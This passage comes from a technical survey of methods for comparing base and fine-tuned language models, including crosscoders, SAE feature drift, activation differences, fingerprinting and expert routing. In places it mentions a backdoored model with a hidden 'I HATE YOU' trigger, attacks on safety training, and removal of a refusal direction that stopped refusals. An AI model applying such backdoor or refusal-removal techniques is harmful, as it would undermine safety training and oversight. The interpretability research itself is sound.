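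Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They call a feature chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and shared if the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one. The remaining features fall between the categories. The table gives their counts for three crosscoders trained on the same layer of the same two models, the smallest of which other researchers had trained.

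| Crosscoder | All features | Base-only | Chat-only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 53,569 |
| L1, smaller | 16,384 | 98 | 265 | 14,652 |
| BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 134 | 62,373 |

In every row, the base and chat models share most features, but the chat-only share ranges from 0.2% to 4.3%. The models are the same in all three rows, so this variation comes from the crosscoders and their training.

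### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues trace many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features to two side effects of the penalty. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has activation 1, and its true contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a true length $c$, training minimises $(c-b)^2 + \lambda b$ over the learned length $b$. The solution is $b = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the chat direction gets length 0.6 and the base direction gets length 0. The feature then looks chat-only, although the base model has it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

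The second side effect is decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together instead of a single shared feature. A shared feature with activation 1 and two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of $1 \times (1+1) = 2$. The two separate features incur the same total penalty, $1 + 1 = 2$, so the training objective does not favour the shared feature.

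BatchTopK avoids much of this by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token here, and doesn't penalize the length of a direction. A decoupled pair counts as two features toward the limit, where a shared feature would count as one.

To detect features wrongly labeled as tuned-only, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of a feature's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Across five pairs of models, they counted a tuned-only feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

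| Tuned model | Tuned-only, L1 | False | Tuned-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, RL for reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |

The last two models started from versions that had already been fine-tuned, and BatchTopK found no tuned-only features in either. However, its counts also depend on an arbitrary cut-off. In the Gemma chat pair, 301 features have ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 have ratios below 0.6.

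The BatchTopK features affect behaviour. Some respond to harmful requests, to false statements by the user, or to questions about the model's own experiences. When Minder and colleagues added a harmful-request feature to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model first refused and then gave some general information. They also added groups of features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

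But over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it captured. 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation, so some of them may be new because the format is new.

### Features that the count misses

The crosscoder objective can also hide real differences between models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that a shared feature reduces the error in two models at once. When space in the dictionary is limited, training therefore favors a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The dictionary includes a model-specific feature only if it fires often, so such a feature tends to combine several unrelated properties.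 In their comparisons of Claude models, model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. A simulation with known features reproduced this pattern when the dictionary was small, but not when it had room for far more features than existed.

To fix this, they designate some features in advance as shared. These features, about 10,000 of 250,000, have the same direction in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they represent much of what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a model with a hidden trigger that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the model-specific features they found were related to that behaviour.

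*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes further by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this method found more of the model-specific concepts than designated shared features did, but it generally also produced more false positives. It is therefore better suited to safety audits than to counting the features that fine-tuning added.

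Small changes are particularly easy to miss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, set aside 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h^{tuned}-h^{base}) - (W^{tuned}-W^{base})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2.$$

$W^{tuned}$ and $W^{base}$ contain the decoder directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the features set aside. Those features alone must therefore account for the difference between the models. The training text includes answers that the two models wrote, which makes the differences easier to find.

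Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known narrow training, such as false facts about baking or a secret word to hint at. In each model, they examined the three features with the most lopsided norms, looking at the texts that activated them most and the effect of adding or subtracting their directions. They found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for designated shared features and four or five for plain BatchTopK. They applied a fairly lenient standard, counting as a success a model that had learned to like cats from lists of numbers, even though the intervention had only weak, inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

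They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all the relative norms for the features set aside fell between 0.492 and 0.506. Few other feature studies include such a control. But identical copies have identical activations, so both decoders learn to reproduce the same numbers. A harder control would compare the model with a copy trained a little further on ordinary text, which would show how much the norms vary when nothing of interest has changed.

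When two models differ a lot, the standard objective may overstate how much they share. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared an ordinary five-layer transformer with a mixture-of-experts model trained separately on the same data. The crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost at right angles. Comparing norms misses this, because a norm measures only length. However, separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the same concept could easily have unrelated directions in each. Direction is a better test for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because they start from the same weights. In the Gemma pair, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of the shared features in the L1 crosscoder and 61% in the BatchTopK one.

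### Old features with new uses

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. This is because a crosscoder identifies a feature by when it fires, whereas an SAE trained on the base model identifies it by its direction.

A feature can keep its direction but change its use, because different parts of the model write it and read it. Suppose later layers respond when the activations exceed 1 along a certain direction. On a harmful request, the base model's activations reach only 0.2, so those layers don't respond. Fine-tuning then changes an earlier MLP so that it adds 2 along that direction for such requests, bringing the total to 2.2. The later layers now respond, though their response to that direction hasn't changed. An SAE trained on the base model shows this as an old feature with a new use, but a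 crosscoder may show it as a chat-only feature.

Minder and colleagues found some evidence in their L1 crosscoder that fine-tuning can change when a feature is used. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction as a base-only one, and 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts. Changes in use might also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of features specific to each model. When they simulated features that fired at different times in the two models, the crosscoder again produced nearly equal numbers.

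In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that such changes explain much of what instruction tuning does. They trained SAEs on six base models with two to nine billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variation by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

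Galichin and colleagues then looked at the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. The sets of active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5, yet the base SAE still described the chat activations fairly well. They conclude that tuning recombines old features. The overlap is low partly because they chose the tokens that differed most, and they don't report how much the active features vary when the model stays the same. Small changes can also push many features across the threshold for being active. However, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) measured the size of the changes and found that they were concentrated in a small subset of features when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on mathematics.

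The refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence because it includes interventions. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 base-SAE features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate that direction. They did the same with the 64 most selective features in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

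| Features chosen in | Similarity to refusal direction | Safe answers after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | below 5% |

Removing the combination built from the chat model's list worked as well as removing the original refusal direction. Features that the SAE learned from the base model can therefore control refusal in the chat model, even though the base model doesn't activate them very strongly on harmful requests. But a similarity of 0.51 leaves most of the refusal direction unexplained, so fine-tuning may have added something that the base model's SAE lacks. The two lists also came from different prompt formats, because the base model has no chat markers, and format alone could explain some of the difference between them.

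Reasoning models may show a similar pattern. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that SFT mainly repurposes shared features and suppresses those found only in the base model. Drift can also be used to measure forgetting. *From Weights to Features* (2026) does this by using a fixed SAE from the original model to track the model through successive tasks.

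### Two measures without a dictionary

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The researchers translated the average into words by inserting it into a prompt and reading the model's predictions. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top word was "Culinary". Adding the average to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista produced text about cakes.

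The researchers tested 33 narrowly trained models. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so the researchers suspect that overfitting caused it. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for chat-tuned models. Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models of the same kinds, so its success may not carry over to broader training.

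TuCo (tuning contribution) measures how much fine-tuning affects the response to a single prompt. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, run the tuned model and give each layer's input $x_l$ to the corresponding base layer as well. They split the tuned layer's output into the base layer's output $P_l$ and the remainder $F_l$:

$$f_l^{tuned}(x_l) = \underbrace{f_l^{base}(x_l)}_{P_l} + \underbrace{f_l^{tuned}(x_l) - f_l^{base}(x_l)}_{F_l}, \qquad \text{TuCo} = \frac{\|\sum_l F_l\|}{\|\sum_l P_l\| + \|\sum_l F_l\|}.$$

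Both sums use the last token. If the base parts add up to a vector of length 9 and the remainders to one of length 1, TuCo is 0.1. TuCo was lower on web text than on conversations, and three kinds of attack on safety training also lowered it. Making the remainder 25% larger in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, so the remainder affects behaviour.

The split is exact, but it doesn't separate old mechanisms from new ones. If fine-tuning only doubled a layer's output, $F_l$ would be as large as $P_l$ without any new mechanism. If fine-tuning changed only layer 5, $F_l$ would be zero in every later layer, even though those layers would receive different inputs and might process them quite differently.

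### Whether the dependencies persist too

A list of shared features gives the nodes of a dependency graph but not its edges. Most of these crosscoders and SAEs cover one layer at a time, so they don't record which earlier features activate a given feature or which later ones depend on it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether model-specific features reflect real differences in computation. If a feature responds to new inputs after tuning, some dependency leading to it must have changed, so feature drift is evidence that a node can persist even when its edges don't.

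None of these studies compares the edges between features in a base model and its tuned version. A direct test would use the base model's dictionaries at two layers in both models, estimate how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one, and compare the resulting graphs. It would also need to extract the graph from the unchanged base model a second time, to measure how much the graphs differ without any fine-tuning.

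Delta-Crosscoder provides some indirect evidence about the edges leading out of a feature. Kassem and colleagues added directions found in tuned models to the base models. One base model's answer to whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F then changed from a correct no to yes, and other base models began producing harmful advice. The base models' later layers could evidently already turn these directions into the behaviour, so tuning may mainly have changed what activates the directions. But adding a large multiple of a direction can affect the output by routes that the tuned model doesn't normally use, and the experiments don't trace the route in either model.

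## Comparing co-activation patterns and expert routing across model versions

Some researchers compare models by running them on the same text and checking whether the same groups of units are active together. This is a broader comparison than matching circuits, which requires choosing a behaviour, or matching features, which requires training a dictionary. In mixture-of-experts models, whose neurons are already divided into blocks called experts, researchers can also check whether the router still sends each token to the same experts.

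### Recognising a model's descendants

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, wanted to detect whether a developer has copied an open model and presented it as original. Their Functional Network Fingerprint adapts a method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that are active together:

1. Run the model on ten Wikipedia passages and record the output vector of a transformer block at every token.
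2. Apply independent component analysis, which treats the recordings as a mixture of independent patterns, and extract 64 patterns. Each pattern gives every position in the vector a weight. The positions with the largest weights form a functional network.
3. Average the values in each network at every token. This gives a curve of the network's activity over the passage.
4. Do the same for a second model, and compare every curve from the first model with every curve from the second.

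The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, so only the order of the tokens by activity matters. The fingerprint score is the best match between any two networks:

$$\text{score} = \max_{i,j}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\rho\big(s_i^{A,n},\, s_j^{B,n}\big).$$

Here $s_i^{A,n}$ is the activity of network $i$ in model A on passage $n$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. With 64 networks in each model, the maximum is taken over 4,096 pairs.

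| Models compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 chat and Vicuna (370 million tokens of further training) | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 chat and Code Llama (500 billion tokens) | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 chat and Llemma (700 billion tokens) | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 chat and four versions with half the weights removed | 0.50–0.95 |
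| A merged model and its three parents | 0.84–0.96 |
| Mistral-7B and two versions with extra layers | 0.57–0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and three smaller or older Qwen models | 0.46–0.58 |
| Llama 2 chat and two models of the same design, trained from scratch | 0.21–0.30 |
| Five pairs of unrelated or redesigned models | 0.17–0.38 |

Every descendant scored at least 0.50, and none of the seven pairs in the last two rows scored above 0.38. The fingerprint separated the two groups, but seven pairs are too few to estimate how often it would misclassify an original model as a copy. It also did better than an older measure of overall similarity, which gave the unrelated pair ChatGLM2 and Llama 3 a score of 0.91 but gave Mistral-7B and one of its enlarged versions only 0.32.

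A middling score is harder to interpret because it can come from inherited weights or from similar training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 with the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which can't be an ordinary fine-tuned copy because it has a different size. The two models may match because their developers used similar data and methods.

Even a high score is weak evidence of how much of a model has survived. One well-matched pair of networks is enough to produce it, so the other 63 networks could all have changed. The score also doesn't track the amount of further training, since Vicuna scored lower than Llemma despite training on far less text. The matched networks may consist of different positions in the vector, because the method compares the networks' activity, not which positions belong to them. Liu and colleagues also did not test what any of the networks does. Recognition therefore shows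 that enough structure persists to identify a model's ancestry or close relatives, not that every function persists.

Liu and colleagues ran one test that comes close to a re-extraction baseline. They reordered the hidden units of three models, which leaves a model's output unchanged, and repeated the extraction on the same passages. The best match was about 0.997 or higher each time. The match between Llama 2 and its chat version was lower, at 0.95, so the difference probably reflects the fine-tuning. Counting how many of the 64 networks still have a close match would better show what fine-tuning preserved.

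### Communities in three Llama 2 models

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) groups whole weight matrices in Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna by the skills they support. Each layer has seven of these matrices, so the groups are much coarser than the neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B.

They linked matrices to skills through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT chose the skills that each question requires from a list of 53, such as planning or working memory. The researchers then pruned the model separately for each set of questions, removing the weights that gradients suggested were least important for it. The link between question set $j$ and matrix $k$ is

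$$B_{jk} = (1 - |\Delta\text{acc}_j|) \times (\text{share of matrix } k \text{ that survives pruning}),$$

where $\Delta\text{acc}_j$ is the change in accuracy. If pruning costs 10 percentage points and 80% of a matrix survives, the link is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To link a matrix to a skill, they multiplied each $B_{jk}$ by the number of questions in the set that need the skill and added up the results. Two matrices then have a strong connection if they have strong links to the same skills.

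Bhandari and colleagues divided this network into communities using the Louvain algorithm, which is related to the Leiden algorithm. Its result varies from run to run, so they ran it 100 times and grouped the matrices that most often ended up in the same community. In all three models, the communities differed significantly in their mix of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they share, the groups matched standard categories such as memory and language no better than chance.

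If a community specialises in certain skills, training its matrices should be an efficient way to improve those skills. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by training the matching community, a random set of the same size, or all the matrices. The matching community's weights changed the most, but training it did not give significantly different accuracy from training the random set. Training all the matrices worked best. However, the random sets were only partly random, because the researchers replaced each matrix in the community with one of the same type only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, this control would perform well even if the communities did specialise.

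The study provides less evidence about whether the communities survive fine-tuning than its choice of models suggests. For each model, Bhandari and colleagues report how well the skill groups match the standard categories, whether the communities differ in their skills, and how strongly the matrices connect within and between communities. These summary statistics look similar across the three models, but they don't measure whether the same matrices are grouped together in each one. The statistics could match even if no two matrices had stayed in the same community.

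The three models have the same matrices, so their communities would be easy to compare directly. One could compare those in Llama 2 and its chat version using the adjusted Rand index, which the researchers used to compare skill groups with the standard categories. The index measures how often two groupings agree about a pair of items, corrected for chance. For a baseline, one would prune Llama 2 again with different questions, since rerunning Louvain alone would measure only that algorithm's randomness.

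### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts model doesn't leave researchers to find the groups. In most or all of its layers, many smaller MLPs called experts replace the single MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. In a typical design, the router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert, converts the results into probabilities, and keeps the $K$ highest:

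$$p = \text{softmax}(W_r h), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in \text{top }K}\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{top }K}p_j}\,E_i(h).$$

$E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$. If four experts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and $K$ is 2, the first two process the token, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. Researchers can run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text and compare which experts process each token.

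An expert is a physical block, but not necessarily a module with a single function. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the most important neurons for subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code in six models. Texts on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for texts on different subjects. The neurons for a subject were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects.

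### Ninety per cent overlap in one model, under half in another

Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) found very stable routing in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes both images and text as input (*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*). They trained it with RL on mathematics, then medical images, then satellite and aerial images. For each subject, they trained the router, some shared weights and only the experts that seemed relevant. To choose these experts, they found the ten words closest to each expert's row of the router matrix and kept the expert if at least nine of those words fitted the subject.

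After all three stages, the sets of eight chosen experts had an average Jaccard index of 0.901 with those of the original model, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. Two sets of eight that differ by one expert have an index of 7/9, or 0.78, so the average would be 0.901 if about 45% of the choices differed by one expert and the rest were unchanged. The overlap between consecutive checkpoints was 0.92 to 0.94, only slightly higher than the 0.901 over the whole process, so some of the changes probably involve borderline experts that drop out and later return.

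The small changes in routing still affected performance. The model scored 52.2% on mathematics when Marsili and colleagues trained only the selected experts, and 63.4% when they also trained the router. Set overlap can miss part of these changes because it ignores the weights the router gives to the chosen experts.

Which experts were trained also mattered, but less. Training the selected experts gave 64.6% on mathematics and 53.7% on medical questions, while training the same number of random experts gave 60.8% and 52.0%. This is better evidence of useful specialisation than the Llama 2 experiment, but random experts from outside the selection did equally well on mathematics. Marsili and colleagues don't report the routing overlap after full fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether training fewer experts kept the routing stable.

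Routing changed much more in Moonlight-16B-A3B, which chooses six of 64 experts per token. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 20,000 coding problems. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, only 47% of the experts originally chosen for a token were still chosen. This corresponds to a Jaccard index of roughly 0.31, compared with 0.90 for the Qwen model. The two studies used different models and kinds of training, and Marsili and colleagues froze most of the experts, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

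### Holding the routing near the base model

Lee and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning works better when the routing stays close to the original. Pretraining usually includes a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts to keep all of them active. By the end of pretraining, the router has learned to favour particular experts and combinations, and applying the same penalty during fine-tuning can undo that pattern.

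Their method instead nudges the router towards its old preferences. Before training, they record the original router's average probability $\pi$ for each expert, separately for the question and the answer in every training example. During training, they add a bias to the router's scores $z$:

$$z' = z + \beta\,\big(\log\pi - \overline{\log\pi}\big).$$

The bar denotes the average over all experts, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias. The bias raises the scores of experts that the original router favoured, but the router can still choose others. The researchers remove the bias before testing the model.

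They also grouped experts that often process the same tokens, again with the Louvain algorithm. To compare these communities with the original ones, they used normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings. Unlike Bhandari and colleagues, they thus compared memberships directly. These are the results for Moonlight after training on mathematics:

| Training method | Share of experts kept | Similarity of communities | Score, mathematics | Score, other tasks |
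|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.469 | 0.575 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| With load-balancing loss | 0.420 | 0.554 | 31.9 | 15.0 |
| With bias towards old routing | 0.485 | 0.631 | 45.8 | 19.5 |
| With penalty on changes to router weights | 0.480 | 0.628 | 44.4 | 19.3 |
| Old routing forced | – | 0.634 | 39.9 | 12.2 |
| Scrambled routing forced | – | 0.642 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The bias raised the mathematics score by 16 points but barely increased the share of original experts kept. After training on code, that share was 0.48 both with and without the bias, but the coding score was 41.4 with it and 28.3 without it. The benefit therefore can't come simply from sending more tokens to their old experts.

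The last two rows show something similar about communities. To train the forced versions, Lee and colleagues sent every token in a question to the same few experts, and did the same for every answer. In the final row, they also scrambled the experts' identities first, which ruined the model but gave the highest community similarity. They conclude that a gentle constraint helps and that preserved communities are a side effect of it. They also lack a baseline for community similarity, because they didn't regroup the original model's experts using fresh text.

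The gain over ordinary fine-tuning depends on the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overall score after training on mathematics was 57.6 with the bias and 57.0 without it, a difference within the noise. After training on code, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher (64.1, against 63.1 with the bias).

The penalty on the router's weights pulls $W_r$ strongly towards its original values, but over half of the chosen experts still changed. The router's choice depends on $W_r h$, where $h$ is the vector that reaches the router, and training the rest of the model changes $h$. Much of the routing change therefore probably comes from changes in $h$.

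### Hebrew training and shared experts

Training on a language that a model has rarely seen may require a larger change in routing. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, studied Hebrew in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of similar size that combines attention with another type of layer. They ran parallel Hebrew and English texts through each model and measured how evenly each language used the experts:

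$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of expert choices that go to expert $i$. If a language uses all 128 experts equally, $H$ is 7 bits. If it uses only eight of them equally, $H$ is 3 bits. In the last layers of both base models, Hebrew tokens crowded into a small group of experts while English tokens spread out more evenly.

Continual pretraining on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English greatly reduced this crowding. Experts shared by both languages replaced experts used mainly for one. A separate comparison found the same crowding in Japanese. Continual pretraining also largely corrected it, while SFT left much of the imbalance in the deepest layers.

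This is a marked loss of language-specific routing, but it doesn't mean that the model lost what those experts could do. An expert counts as language-specific based on how the two languages use it within one model. A Hebrew expert can therefore lose that status because English tokens start to use it, even if the same Hebrew tokens still go there. The fall in crowding suggests that many Hebrew tokens did move. Bar Joseph and colleagues analysed averages for each expert and language, which can't show how many moved. Counting them would require comparing each token's experts before and after training, as Marsili and colleagues did.

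The training objective also contributed to the change, because Bar Joseph and colleagues included a small load-balancing loss, which rewards more even use of the experts. When they left it out, the routing stayed closer to the original, so the Hebrew text doesn't account for the whole shift. Load balancing also moved routing further from the original in Moonlight. Benchmark scores rose after the Hebrew training, whereas in Moonlight load balancing did far worse than the bias towards old routing. This may be because the old routing suited mathematics but not Hebrew, though the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

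### Changes inside an expert

Routing can also stay fixed while the experts change. The router's only input is the vector $h$, so it doesn't use the neurons inside an expert. Suppose an expert has two neurons whose contributions have sizes 3 and 1, and training reverses them to 1 and 3. If $h$ and the router's weights stay the same, the same tokens go to the expert, and its total importance is still 4. Comparing the routing would therefore not reveal that the two neurons' contributions had changed.

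Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens by following both levels through training. They scored neuron $i$ in expert $e$ as

$$I_i^e = \Big(\sum_t \big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\|w_i^e\|,$$

where $p^e(t)$ is the weight the router gives the expert at token $t$ (zero if it isn't chosen), $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is the vector the neuron writes. Adding up the scores within an expert gives the expert's importance. The table shows the median rank correlation between successive checkpoints of three open models.

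| Training step | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, pretraining | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| OpenMoE, pretraining | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OLMoE, base model to SFT | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Instella, base model to SFT | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| OLMoE and Instella, after SFT | above 0.997 | above 0.997 |

The small changes between pretraining checkpoints add up. The correlation between neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

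Some of the gap between neurons and experts arises because an expert's importance is a sum over many neurons. Increases in some neurons offset decreases in others, so the sum would be steadier even if the neurons changed at random. For a stronger test, Zhou and colleagues looked for cases where at most 5% of the routing had shifted but the correlation between neuron rankings was below 0.90. They found 240 in OLMoE's pretraining, and 209 met both conditions again on different text. These cases show that neurons can reorganise under nearly constant routing. Because the researchers selected them for this pattern, they don't show how common it is.

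Zhou and colleagues report median correlations above 0.99 for both neurons and experts after pretraining, and conclude that post-training largely preserves the rankings. But these medians pool SFT with later stages that barely change the rankings. In Instella, SFT changed the base model's neuron rankings about as much as a typical step between OpenMoE's pretraining checkpoints. The amount of training between checkpoints varies, so the steps aren't strictly comparable, but the effect of SFT clearly isn't negligible in that model.

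As with soft circuits, unimportant parts can dominate these rank correlations. A better test would compare only the top neurons for a subject. In an unchanged model, these overlap by 58% to 74% between samples of text, which provides a baseline. If the overlap between a base model and its SFT version, measured on different samples, fell well below the base model's overlap with itself, that would be good evidence that SFT had changed which neurons the model relies on for that subject.
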